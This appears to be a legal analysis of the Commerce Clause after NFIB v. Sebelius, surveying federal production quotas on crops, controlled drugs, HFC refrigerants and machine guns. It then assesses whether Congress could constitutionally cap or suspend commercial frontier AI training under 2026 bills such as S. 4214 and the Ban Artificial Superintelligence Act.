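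Going without insurance had a large economic effect. Hospitals and doctors treat many uninsured people who cannot pay, and Congress found that this care cost $43 billion in 2008. Providers passed the cost on to insurers, who passed it on to families through higher premiums. If the size of the effect had been all that mattered, the government would have won at least as easily as it did against Filburn.

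### Roberts on the meaning of "regulate"

Roberts started from the constitutional text, writing that the power to regulate commerce "presupposes the existence of commercial activity to be regulated". He noted that the Constitution lets Congress coin money as well as regulate its value, and raise armies as well as make rules for them. If the power to regulate something included the power to create it, he reasoned, Congress would not have needed separate powers to coin money and raise armies. In a joint dissent, Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito agreed with him about the commerce power and relied on definitions of "regulate" from the founding period.

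The government argued that nearly everyone is already in the market for health care, since nearly everyone will need it at some point. Roberts answered that Congress cannot control what people do today based on what they will probably do later. The mandate fell most heavily on healthy young adults, who might need little care for years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Power to Regulate Commerce* (2014) describes another argument, that health care is unusual because people receive it even when they cannot pay, leaving others to bear the cost. Roberts thought this reasoning would let Congress order people to buy things to solve almost any problem.

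Roberts worried about aggregation, because almost any decision not to buy something has a large effect once a court adds up everyone who makes it. He gave the example of diet. Americans who eat badly raise the cost of health care, so on the government's theory Congress could order everyone to buy vegetables.

Chief Justice Roberts did not think *Wickard* went far enough to support the individual mandate. He repeated Rehnquist's description of the case as far-reaching, as Alt and colleagues note, but he reasoned that Filburn was growing wheat and Congress limited something he had chosen to do. The mandate would let Congress regulate people "precisely because they are doing nothing".

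### Ginsburg's replies

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four justices who would have upheld the mandate under the commerce power, denied that Congress had created any commerce. The markets for health care and health insurance existed long before 2010, and the mandate changed how people paid for health care. More than 60 percent of uninsured people visited a doctor or hospital within a year, and nearly 90 percent would do so within five years. In her view, uninsured people were already consumers of health care and left others to pay part of the bill.

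She also argued that the Court had often let Congress act on predictions. Filburn had to limit his wheat, and Monson had to stop growing cannabis, partly because the crop might later reach the market. This is a good answer to Roberts's point about future purchases but not to his main point, because Filburn and Monson were both growing the regulated crop when the federal rule applied to them.

Ginsburg's criticism of the distinction between activity and inactivity is harder to dismiss. She compared it to the old distinction between "direct" and "indirect" effects, which the Court had abandoned as unworkable. Someone who declines to buy insurance can be described as inactive or as choosing to self-insure. Roberts replied that an economist might see no difference between doing something and doing nothing, but that the framers, as practical statesmen, would have. His reply appeals to common sense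 more than it defines the distinction. Still, the distinction is usually easier to apply than the one between economic and noneconomic activity, because a judge can ask whether a person could obey the law by doing nothing.

Ginsburg said that to uphold a law requiring people to buy vegetables, a court would have to assume they would eat what they bought, cook it healthily and give up worse food. The Court had rejected that kind of chain of inferences in *Lopez*. She also trusted voters to stop such a law. But her first point works only when the benefit depends on what people do after the purchase. If Congress ordered every household to buy a new car to support the car industry, the purchase itself would have the desired effect, and the chain would be as short as the one in *Wickard*. Under her reasoning, the main check on that law would be political, and Roberts wanted a legal limit.

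### Why the mandate was not "proper"

The government also argued that the mandate was necessary to make the insurance reforms work, since insurers could not accept every sick applicant unless healthy people also paid premiums. Scalia had reasoned similarly in *Raich*, where he accepted control of home-grown cannabis as a means of eliminating the interstate trade. Roberts answered that even if the mandate was "necessary", it was not a "proper" means under the Necessary and Proper Clause.

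Roberts reasoned that the Necessary and Proper Clause gives Congress only powers incidental to those the Constitution lists. In earlier cases, Congress had used the clause to control people whose own actions, such as growing a banned drug or committing a federal crime, had already brought them under federal authority. With the mandate, Congress would first bring people into a market and then regulate them because they were in it. Roberts considered this a "great substantive and independent" power, a phrase from *McCulloch* for a power the clause cannot supply. He wrote that Congress has no police power over "individuals as such, as opposed to their activities".

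Ginsburg objected that the Court had previously found federal laws improper when they gave orders to state governments, which the mandate did not do. She also complained that Roberts had not explained how a judge should tell an independent power from an incidental one. He had not, but he did say the mandate was improper because it applied to people who had done nothing to come within federal authority.

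In 2026, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagreed about whether the federal ban on home distilling was "proper." The Fifth Circuit held that it was not, because it invaded the states' police power. The Sixth Circuit held that it was, because its purpose was to collect revenue and the Constitution did not expressly forbid it. Alt and colleagues cite *NFIB* against the Sixth Circuit, arguing that a means does not become proper just because it is necessary. They are right about that, but Roberts's specific objection does not help a home distiller much, because someone who runs a still is already doing something and the ban only requires that person to stop.

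### Whether the commerce ruling is binding

After rejecting the commerce argument, Roberts upheld the mandate under the taxing power. As the Fourth Circuit summarizes his reasons, people would make the payment to the Treasury with their tax returns, and it would raise about $4 billion a year by 2017. Anyone who paid instead of buying insurance had "fully complied with the law". Roberts compared the payment to a $50 charge on homeowners without energy-efficient windows, which he said everyone would recognize as a tax whatever Congress called it.

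This outcome started a dispute about the commerce passage. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's holdings (the rulings that decide a case) but not its dicta (remarks the decision did not need). Because the mandate survived as a tax, the discussion of commerce was arguably unnecessary. Willamette Law Online's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) lists no other justice as joining Roberts's section on commerce. The other four votes for his conclusion came from justices who dissented from the judgment, and dissents do not normally make law.

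In *United States v. Robbins*, Judge Guido Calabresi (2013) wrote for a federal appeals court that *NFIB* "may not say anything binding about the Commerce Clause at all", and noted that two other appeals courts had left the question open. But he also mentioned a counterexample, Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in a 1978 university admissions case, which became the standard that courts used for race-conscious admissions even though no majority joined it.

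Two good arguments support treating the passage as a holding. First, Roberts explained that he read the mandate as a tax only because the commerce power could not support it as a command, so the commerce ruling was a necessary step in his own reasoning. Second, the section on taxes, which four other justices did join, describes the commerce ruling as a holding of the Court. The Congressional Research Service calls Roberts's opinion controlling.

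The dispute has had limited practical effect. In both *Robbins* and *Liberty University*, the judges assumed the limit was binding and still upheld the federal law. A lower court would also take a risk by approving a new purchase mandate against the stated view of five justices.

### Caps, bans and orders to produce

Congress might order a farmer to grow no more than 200 bushels of wheat, to grow none, or to grow or buy some. The farmer can obey the cap or the ban by leaving the field empty. Only the order to grow or buy requires action from a farmer who may have had nothing to do with wheat, and it is the only one that *NFIB* rules out. A court could still strike down a cap or ban for other reasons, for example because the activity is not economic.

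The Supreme Court held in *Champion v. Ames* (1903), also known as the *Lottery Case*, that Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce can include the power to prohibit it. That holding would count against a challenger who argued that a ban doesn't "regulate" an activity because regulating means directing how it is done. An 1895 law had made it a crime to send lottery tickets from one state to another, and prosecutors charged Charles Champion with conspiring to ship two tickets for a Paraguayan lottery from Dallas to Fresno. His lawyers argued that Congress could regulate this trade but not prohibit it.

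Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for five justices, asked why Congress should have to tolerate a harmful interstate trade and control only how people carried it on. The Constitution does not define a legitimate regulation, and *McCulloch* had left the choice of means to Congress. He gave the example of diseased cattle, for which Congress could require inspection before transport or forbid transport entirely. The Sherman Act likewise regulated commerce by making certain contracts illegal.

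Harlan limited the ruling in two ways. He noted that the 1895 law did not cover ticket sales within a single state, and he declined to say whether Congress could arbitrarily exclude any useful article from interstate trade. The Supreme Court read the case narrowly in *Hammer*, but it later overruled *Hammer*, and in *Raich* it upheld a ban on production itself. Barnett's historical argument against such bans is therefore an argument for changing the law. The four dissenters in *NFIB* did not adopt it, and one of them, Scalia, had voted to uphold the ban in *Raich*.

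### Orders close to the line

Some caps have nearly the same effect as an order to buy. Jackson did not deny that the wheat quota forced some farmers to buy what they could have grown, and he wrote that stimulating commerce is a way of regulating it, just as restricting it is. That statement fits Ginsburg's view better than Roberts's. The quota still differed in form from the insurance mandate, because a farmer over the quota could keep fewer animals or use other feed, and someone who had never grown wheat owed nothing. The practical difference is small when people cannot do without the product. If Congress limited private wells and a household's only other source was a water company, the limit would work much like an order to buy water. Under *NFIB* a court would probably still treat it as a restriction on wells, which suggests that Roberts's rule depends more on what Congress commands than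 on how the command affects people.

A duty to test a product is easier to defend if it applies only to those who choose to make or sell it, because anyone can avoid it by staying out of the business. The cattle inspection Harlan described is an early example, and in *Liberty University* the Fourth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a much more expensive duty. The Affordable Care Act also required employers with at least fifty full-time workers to offer affordable health coverage or make a payment. Liberty University, which had about 3,900 employees, argued that this too was an order to buy an unwanted product.

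The judges disagreed because every employer is already in the market for labor, and health coverage is part of what it pays its workers. They compared the requirement to a minimum wage and added that employers could insure their workers themselves instead of buying a policy. In December 2013, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Liberty University v. Lew*. Because the reasoning depends on a close connection between the duty and the existing business, it would support requiring a company to run safety tests on its own products, but it would be a weak defense of a law ordering carmakers to buy vegetables.

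An order to destroy something already made is harder to classify as limiting or compelling an activity, because the owner may only be keeping the thing and has to act to comply. The government's best answer is that the owner chose to make or acquire it. Calabresi reasoned similarly about a convicted sex offender who had moved from New York to Nevada without updating his registration, and who argued that Congress was punishing inactivity. Calabresi replied that sex offenders had in a sense "opted in" through their earlier crimes, and that this man's move across state lines had triggered the duty to update.

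Congress can also avoid compelling the owner to act by having officials seize the goods. In *Hipolite Egg Co. v. United States* (1911), the Court allowed the seizure of adulterated eggs after they had reached a buyer in another state, and the agents in *Raich* destroyed Monson's plants themselves. After *Lopez*, the government would still need a basis for controlling possession, such as a jurisdictional element or a wider scheme like the drug laws.

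### Suspending work and ordering it

A suspension is a temporary ban, so *NFIB* gives a company no defense against it. If Congress suspended large AI training runs, a developer could comply by leaving its chips idle. The developer might lose a lot of money, but it would not have to enter any market or buy anything.

An order that the same company begin safety research while its training was suspended would be much more vulnerable to challenge. The government could argue that the company was still active in the industry because it employed engineers and sold older models. That argument is reasonable if the research concerns products the company still sells, weak if the company has left the business, and weaker still if it was never in it. In a 2013 case that Calabresi quotes, Roberts wrote that a past federal conviction does not give Congress a "perpetual interest" in what a person later does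 within one state. A company that once trained models would have at least as good a claim to be free of federal control as a person with a past conviction.

Congress could get the research done in other ways. It could make the research a condition of resuming training, so the requirement would apply only to companies that chose to resume. It could also pay for the research or tax companies that did none. The tax would have to leave companies a real choice between paying and doing the research, because Roberts warned that a charge can become so punitive that the taxing power no longer supports it.

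## Federal production quotas and bans since Wickard

Since 1942 Congress has limited the output of crops, medicines, refrigerants and machine guns. These laws limit how much producers make or sell, so the *NFIB* rule against compelling people to act does not affect them. They differ in who sets the total, how officials divide it, the penalty for overproduction, and whether a company can break the law by making something it never sells. Appeals courts have examined the commerce power most closely in machine gun cases, and the main decisions on refrigerants do not discuss it.

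### Crop quotas after Filburn

Wheat growers ended the quota by voting it down. Quotas had applied to every wheat crop from 1954 to 1963, and the Kennedy administration wanted tighter controls for 1964. A 1962 law dropped the exemption for farms with fifteen acres or less and gave small growers a vote. In May 1963 only about 48 percent of those voting accepted the quota, which needed two-thirds, even though rejecting it meant much lower price supports. Congress helped growers the next year with a voluntary programme that paid farmers who stayed within their acreage allotments. Congress has never repealed the quota provisions, but later farm laws have kept suspending them.

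Jackson had expected politics to restrain the commerce power, and in this case it did. But the statute let wheat growers vote the quota down, an advantage few regulated industries share.

Peanut quotas lasted until 2002. In their last two decades, farmers could grow as many peanuts as they liked, but they could sell only their quota for food in the United States. They had to export the rest or sell it to mills that crushed it for oil. A farmer who sold more than the quota for domestic food owed a penalty of 140 percent of the support price. When Congress ended the system, it paid quota owners 55 cents per pound of quota over five years.

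Tobacco quotas ended after the 2004 crop. They had become valuable assets that owners could lease to other farmers, and many owners had stopped growing tobacco altogether. Owners would not give up their quotas without compensation, so Congress promised them $7 a pound and growers $3, about $10 billion in all, and charged cigarette makers and importers for it.

Federal law still provides for sugar allotments. When they are in force, the Secretary of Agriculture sets a national total of at least 85 percent of expected consumption. Beet sugar gets 54.35 percent and cane sugar 45.65 percent, and the department divides these amounts among processors, largely by past production. A processor that knowingly sells more than its share owes three times the market value of the excess. It may instead store the surplus at its own expense, export it, or sell it to a processor that has not filled its allotment.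 The allotments therefore mostly restrict sales, as the tobacco quota in *Mulford* did, although the law also lets the Secretary limit cane acreage in Louisiana.

Courts have treated the commerce question for crops as settled since 1942.

### Yearly quotas for controlled drugs

Federal drug law requires the Attorney General to set a yearly production quota for each drug in the two strictest schedules, and the Attorney General has delegated this to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Each quota must cover the country's medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, plus exports and reserve stocks. For five opioids, including oxycodone and fentanyl, a 2018 law also requires the DEA to estimate how much is diverted to illegal use and reduce the quota accordingly.

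The DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) allows manufacturers to make 50,237,652 grams of oxycodone for sale this year, or about 50 metric tons. *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* (Anson, 2026) puts the reduction from the previous year at over 6 percent. The DEA order also allows 150 grams of heroin and 1,200 grams of LSD for the whole country. It sets the quota at zero for every drug in the two schedules that it does not list.

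The DEA assigns each manufacturer a share of the national quota, and the shares together may not exceed it. Manufacturers apply by May 1 of the year before, giving their sales, stocks and production plans. Companies that turn the active ingredient into tablets or vials need a separate procurement quota to buy it. *Bound by Quota* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026) reports that the agency was making about 4,000 decisions a year on individual facilities even before it began dividing their quotas into smaller categories.

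The DEA does not publish each company's share of the oxycodone quota and withholds the underlying data as confidential business information. To show how a quota is divided, Wosińska and Graham use invented shares for hydromorphone, another opioid, with a national quota of 2,000 kilograms. One factory may make 720 kilograms of the active ingredient and another 880, for a total of 1,600. Of that, 1,120 kilograms is for the American market and 480 for export. Three other factories hold procurement quotas that let them buy all of the domestic supply and part of the rest. The agency can use the unassigned 400 kilograms to raise a factory's share during the year without first changing the national total.

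Manufacturers also face limits on unsold stock. Under rules from 2023, a company that makes an active ingredient should hold no more than 40 percent of the amount it ships in a typical year. If its stock exceeds 55 percent, it automatically loses access to additional quota until the stock falls. Making more than the assigned amount is illegal even if no one buys the excess. The manufacturer faces civil fines, and a knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison.

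Congress designed the quotas to keep drugs from leaking into illegal use, but they can also keep medicine from patients. The DEA relies heavily on past sales to estimate need. Wosińska and Graham point out that when a quota is already limiting production, sales reflect only what the quota allowed, so the next estimate may also be too low. DEA officials answer that they also use prescription data and forecasts from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that manufacturing problems cause shortages too. Both explanations can be true. According to DEA notices, the agency adjusted the year's quotas for hydromorphone and several stimulants in November 2026 under a provision on drug shortages, and proposed further changes later that month. In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, Wosińska argues that the FDA should run the system instead.

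The commerce power easily covers these manufacturers, which sell medicine across the country, and it would probably still cover them if the justices narrowed *Raich*.

### From ozone to refrigerant allowances

In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set a multi-year schedule for phasing out production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used as refrigerants, and a related group of chemicals. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and the United States had already joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave companies tradable allowances based on what they had made or imported in earlier years, then reduced the total. New CFC production for ordinary uses ended in 1996.

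Manufacturers replaced many of these chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, or AIM Act, applies the same method to HFCs. Its schedule, set out in the D.C. Circuit's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), caps production at 90 percent of a baseline through 2023, 60 percent from 2024, 30 percent from 2029, 20 percent from 2034 and 15 percent from 2036. A parallel cap covers consumption, which includes imports.

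Nobody may produce an HFC without enough allowances, even if the chemical never leaves the factory. The main exception is for HFCs that a company uses up as raw material for another chemical. The HFC law and the wheat quota law each define the output they cover by the harm Congress wanted to prevent. Filburn's wheat counted against his quota because using it at home affected the price, while an HFC used up as raw material never reaches the air.

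EPA first sets aside allowances for a few priority uses, such as asthma inhalers, and then distributes the rest among companies by market share. To calculate each company's share, it averages the company's three highest years of production between 2011 and 2019 and divides that average by the sum of the averages for all companies.

EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2024) gives the chemical company Chemours a 2025 production allowance of 49,257,821.8 metric tons, weighted by how strongly each gas warms the climate. The table shows the company's estimated allowance after the next reduction, assuming its share and the priority allowances stay the same.

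| | 2025, at 60 percent | 2029, at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| National production cap | 229,521,263 | 114,760,632 |
| Priority allowances | 9,326,172 | 9,326,172 |
| Left for general production | 220,195,091 | 105,434,460 |
| Chemours's share | 22.37% | 22.37% |
| Chemours's allowance | 49,257,822 | about 23,586,000 |

Chemours would lose 52 percent of its allowance when the national cap falls by half, because EPA subtracts the allowances for priority uses before dividing the rest. If EPA also halved the priority allowances, Chemours would lose exactly half. The actual loss could differ from both figures, since the current method of dividing allowances runs only through 2028.

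The weighting lets Chemours keep selling refrigerant under a falling cap by switching to chemicals that count for less. A ton of HFC-134a, a common coolant, counts as 1,430 tons, and a ton of HFC-32 counts as 675. With its 2025 allowance, Chemours could make about 34,000 tons of HFC-134a or 73,000 tons of HFC-32.

Allowances expire at the end of each year. A company that breaks the rules faces Clean Air Act penalties, and EPA can revoke its allowances or bar it from receiving more. EPA took back some companies' 2025 consumption allowances and redistributed them to the other holders, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025*. EPA also states in its notices that an allowance is not a property right, which should make this scheme cheaper to end than the tobacco quota was.

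### The refrigerant cases

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first reviewed the HFC scheme in 2023. It held that companies need allowances for HFCs inside blended refrigerants, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service. But it struck down some of EPA's compliance measures, including a ban on disposable cylinders and an electronic tracking system. Although EPA defended these measures as ways to enforce the cap by catching smugglers, the statute did not authorize them.

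The 2025 case was about who gets the allowances. Choice Refrigerants, a small company that reclaims HFCs and invents blends, argued that Congress had given EPA its own lawmaking power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave decisions to an agency only if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The AIM Act requires EPA to allocate allowances "in accordance with this section" but does not expressly specify how to choose among companies.

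All three judges upheld the statute. They reasoned that Congress had modeled it on the ozone programme, in which EPA allocated allowances by market share, and so expected the agency to do the same with HFCs. They added that the Supreme Court has struck down only two federal laws for excessive delegation, both in 1935.

Choice had a fair point about the text, since the court found the principle mostly in an earlier programme and the statute's history. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Choice Refrigerants (2026) argued that the appeals court's attempt to save the act had worsened the constitutional violation. The company objected to EPA's "unbounded discretion to choose which private parties are entitled to participate" in the market, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. On June 22, 2026, the justices declined to hear the case.

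Congress had left EPA much less discretion over the total, because the statute fixes the percentage for every year. A law that let an agency choose both the cap and who gets a share of it would be easier to challenge. It might still survive, since the DEA decides both for controlled drugs, but drug law requires the DEA to meet the country's legitimate needs.

D.C. Circuit judges concluded that if the allocation provision were struck down, the ban on producing without allowances would have to be struck down too, because Congress would not have wanted one without the other. A drafting mistake about who receives allowances could therefore invalidate the whole cap.

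A second company, IGas, lost a narrower claim that EPA should have counted production and import data from 2020 when calculating market shares. The court accepted the agency's explanation that the pandemic had made that year unrepresentative.

Neither company argued that limiting HFC production exceeds the commerce power, so the decision is not a precedent on that question. The companies probably saw no chance of winning that argument, since they buy and sell refrigerants. The timing of the AIM Act still makes it useful to anyone defending a production cap. Under a 1920 precedent, Congress can sometimes rely on a treaty to pass a law that its other powers would not support, and both the ozone law and the drug quotas carry out treaties. But Congress passed the AIM Act in 2020, two years before the United States ratified the amendment on HFCs. Congress therefore had no binding treaty duty to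 carry out when it set the cap, and the commerce power is the obvious basis for it.

### Machine guns and a quota of zero

The 1986 machine gun ban is a safety measure that doesn't divide production allowances among manufacturers. It criminalizes possessing or transferring a machine gun, except for government use or if the gun was lawfully owned before May 19, 1986. Manufacturers can still supply the military and the police, but the quota on new machine guns for civilians is zero. A violation carries up to ten years in prison.

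*Lopez* put this law in doubt. The ban has no jurisdictional element, and keeping a machine gun at home seems no more economic than carrying a pistol at school. Several appeals courts upheld it anyway, for different reasons. The Tenth Circuit, in *United States v. Wilks* (1995), treated machine guns as things in interstate commerce. The Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Kenney* (1996), relied on the substantial effects test. The Fifth Circuit divided evenly in *United States v. Kirk* (1997), which left a conviction in place without settling whether the ban was constitutional.

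The best-known objection came from Judge Samuel Alito, now a Supreme Court justice, who dissented in *United States v. Rybar* (1996). Raymond Rybar, a licensed gun dealer, had brought two submachine guns to gun shows in Pennsylvania. The Third Circuit upheld his conviction 2–1, relying partly on what Congress had learned about the gun trade when it passed earlier laws. Alito wrote that the ban on possession was the "closest extant relative" of the law struck down in *Lopez*. He argued that possessing a gun was not economic activity, and that if Congress could ban it because guns are useful in crime, Congress could regulate almost anything connected with crime.

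Alito proposed a modest limit. He wrote that Congress could save the ban by adding a jurisdictional element, and that he might also accept evidence that possession within one state affected interstate commerce. In 1996, his reading of *Lopez* was probably better than the majority's. But Rybar's case was a poor example of noneconomic possession, since he was a dealer offering guns at a show, and *Raich* later weakened the argument for other defendants.

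In *United States v. Stewart*, the Ninth Circuit applied *Raich* to homemade machine guns. Robert Stewart of Arizona had been convicted of possessing several machine guns, and in 2003 the court reversed that conviction because he had made the guns himself and had not put them on the market. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Raich*. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that homemade machine guns could enter the interstate market just as home-grown cannabis could. *Stewart* is the closest precedent for a ban on manufacturing a dangerous product for one's own use. If the Supreme Court narrowed *Raich* to exclude noncommercial conduct, *Stewart* would lose its main support.

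Recent challenges to the ban have relied mainly on the Second Amendment. In January 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed a machine gun charge on that ground in *United States v. Brown*. Later that year the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Bridges*. Congress cut the $200 federal tax on silencers and short-barreled rifles to zero from January 2026, but kept the tax on machine guns. Gun owners had already sued to end the registration rules for the untaxed weapons, arguing that the taxing power cannot support a registry that raises no money. Such cases may bring back the commerce power, since it is the government's most obvious alternative basis for the rules.

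### The closest precedent for a dangerous product

The schemes differ in purpose and in how they treat output that nobody sells.

| Scheme | Purpose | Unsold output | Commerce power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat quotas, until 1963 | Higher prices | Covered from 1941 | Upheld by the Supreme Court in 1942 |
| Sugar allotments | Higher prices | Mostly outside the limit, since processors may store it | Follows from the earlier crop cases |
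| Drug quotas | Safety, with enough for patients | Covered, with further limits on stock | *Raich* upheld the same statute's ban on home production |
| HFC allowances | Environment | Covered, except raw material a factory uses up | Not raised in the 2025 case |
| Machine gun ban | Safety | Covered through the ban on possession | Upheld by appeals courts, never decided by the Supreme Court |

The HFC scheme is the closest precedent for limiting a dangerous industrial product. It applies to large companies, limits production itself, and has a purpose other than raising prices. Congress fixed the reductions in advance, so companies had years to prepare. But the scheme is weaker legal authority than it looks, because no court has upheld Congress's power to enact it. A lawyer defending a similar cap would still have to cite *Wickard*, *Darby* and *Raich*.

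A national cap with tradable allowances also suits only some kinds of danger. Warming from HFCs depends on the total released, regardless of which factory made the gas, so companies can trade allowances without increasing the harm. A national total would be a poor safeguard if a single unit of a product could cause a disaster. A cap on the country's combined training compute would have this weakness, because one company could buy enough allowances for a very large run. Congress would need to limit the compute used in each run as well.

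The machine gun ban deals with that problem by forbidding every new civilian machine gun. In one respect it is harder to defend than a limit on industry, because it applies to private owners who are not in business. If Congress can ban possession by a collector, it should be able to ban production by a factory. But the judges who upheld the ban gave different reasons, and some of those reasons depend on the existing trade in guns. A new product might not have an existing trade.

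Drug quotas have the firmest support in court among the safety measures, and they show that Congress can limit a company's unsold stock. However, they do not show how to set a limit for a product that is dangerous in any quantity or whose risks nobody can yet measure. The DEA starts from the amount that patients need and tries to prevent production beyond it, but an agency regulating such a product would have no comparable figure.

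## Whether Congress could cap or suspend commercial frontier training

Congress has never limited AI training, so no court has reviewed such a limit. Any answer must be inferred from the cases on crops, drugs, guns and insurance. Those cases favor Congress where companies train models for sale. The main 2026 bill with settled text makes little use of that advantage.

### The bills

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, on March 25, 2026. It would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centers, where developers train and run models. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each.

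The halt would last until Congress passed further laws on federal approval of AI products, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centers on electricity bills, the climate and nearby communities. One of those laws would also have to expressly lift the halt. The bill also orders the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of chips and computers for AI use to countries without comparable laws.

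S. 4214 would not stop anyone from training a model in an existing data center. Suppose, in round numbers, that an AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40 percent of that speed in practice, and needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. A 20-megawatt site would hold about 13,000 of these chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks.

Sanders's second bill would stop that run. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It would immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter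 to build or sell such systems, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

The same bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan gives two definitions from the text: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, set a lower bar, covering systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. It lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, for companies. For constitutional purposes, the pause is a suspension and the permanent ban is a quota of zero on one kind of model.

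The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). His declaration, made in a Senate speech on December 2, changed no law because only the president can formally declare an emergency. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, supports similar proposals. President Donald Trump opposes such controls and could veto the bill, in which case Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to pass it.

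Other members have proposed less. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill in mid-September and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had a safety bill. Neither had a date for a vote. The wording of an older bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, is more useful here. That bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would require developers of very large models to join a federal testing programme and forbid them to release those models if they refused.

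| | S. 4214 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Work on advanced AI, for a time; superintelligence, permanently | Release of large models by developers outside the testing programme |
| Threshold | AI use "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | 10²⁵ operations or more, for the pause | More than 10²⁶ operations |
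| When it would end | When Congress passes further laws and lifts it | When the new department is staffed and has set rules, for the pause | After seven years, unless Congress renews the programme |
| Penalty | No fine or prison term | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the company | At least $1 million a day |

### A training run as production for sale

The government's simplest defense of a suspension would rest on the substantial effects test. Commercial training is plainly economic activity because it is production for sale. The developer buys or rents chips, pays for electricity and engineers, and sells access to the model across the country. The causal chain from training to interstate commerce is also short. If a developer is barred from training its next model, customers keep using the old one or do without, and chip makers and power companies lose orders.

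There is also little doubt that the industry is large. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* describes capital investment in AI infrastructure as "unprecedented" and as larger and faster than earlier American investment booms. Some experts it cites think the borrowing behind this investment is adding to risks in stock and lending markets. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion worth of projects in 2025. Both sources describe data centers, which also run finished models for customers, so neither measures the effect of training alone. A careful Congress would measure that effect separately, but a court would not need the measurement to conclude that a nationwide halt to frontier training affects interstate commerce.

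The government may not need the aggregation principle for the largest runs. With the chip figures used above, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, excluding salaries, data and failed attempts. A developer that makes several runs at the upper end of that range and sells the results to businesses in every state resembles the steel company of 1937 more than Filburn. Courts could find a substantial effect on interstate commerce by looking at that company alone.

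A $14 million run by a smaller company, by contrast, would probably not move any national price, and its developer could argue that stopping it would not affect commerce. The government would then have to rely on the combined effect of all the runs above the threshold. It could do so because the activity is commercial and, under *Perez*, a judge may not exempt one company from a valid class just because its share is small. The threshold therefore affects how the government argues its case more than whether it wins.

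A suspension of training would shrink the market it regulates, as the wheat quota did. Congress imposed the quota to help growers by raising the price of wheat, whereas proposals to suspend training don't aim to raise the price of AI. Under *Darby*, this difference in purpose is irrelevant, because Congress may restrict commerce for its own reasons. A closer precedent than *Wickard* is *Raich*, where Congress wanted to eliminate the market.

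### Data centers as part of the internet

Congress can regulate the channels and instrumentalities of interstate commerce without showing a substantial effect on that commerce. On September 3, 2026, the Congressional Research Service published a paper on how far this power extends to data centers. According to a summary by Legis1, the paper notes that lower courts have widely treated the internet as a channel and an instrumentality. Data centers perform vital functions in that network, so Congress could directly regulate how companies design, site, build and operate them. The paper adds that no court has directly addressed whether data centers fall within any category of the commerce power.

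This argument works better for S. 4214 than for a limit on training. A data center that answers requests from users in other states resembles a railroad switching yard. During a training run, the chips mostly exchange numbers with one another inside the building, so a site used only for training would look more like a factory beside the railroad. The government could reply that training data arrives over the internet and the finished model leaves the same way, but that reasoning would make every laptop with an internet connection an instrumentality of commerce, and after *Lopez* judges would hesitate to adopt a rule with that result. The argument is much stronger when a developer splits one run between data centers in two states, because the run itself then depends on interstate traffic.

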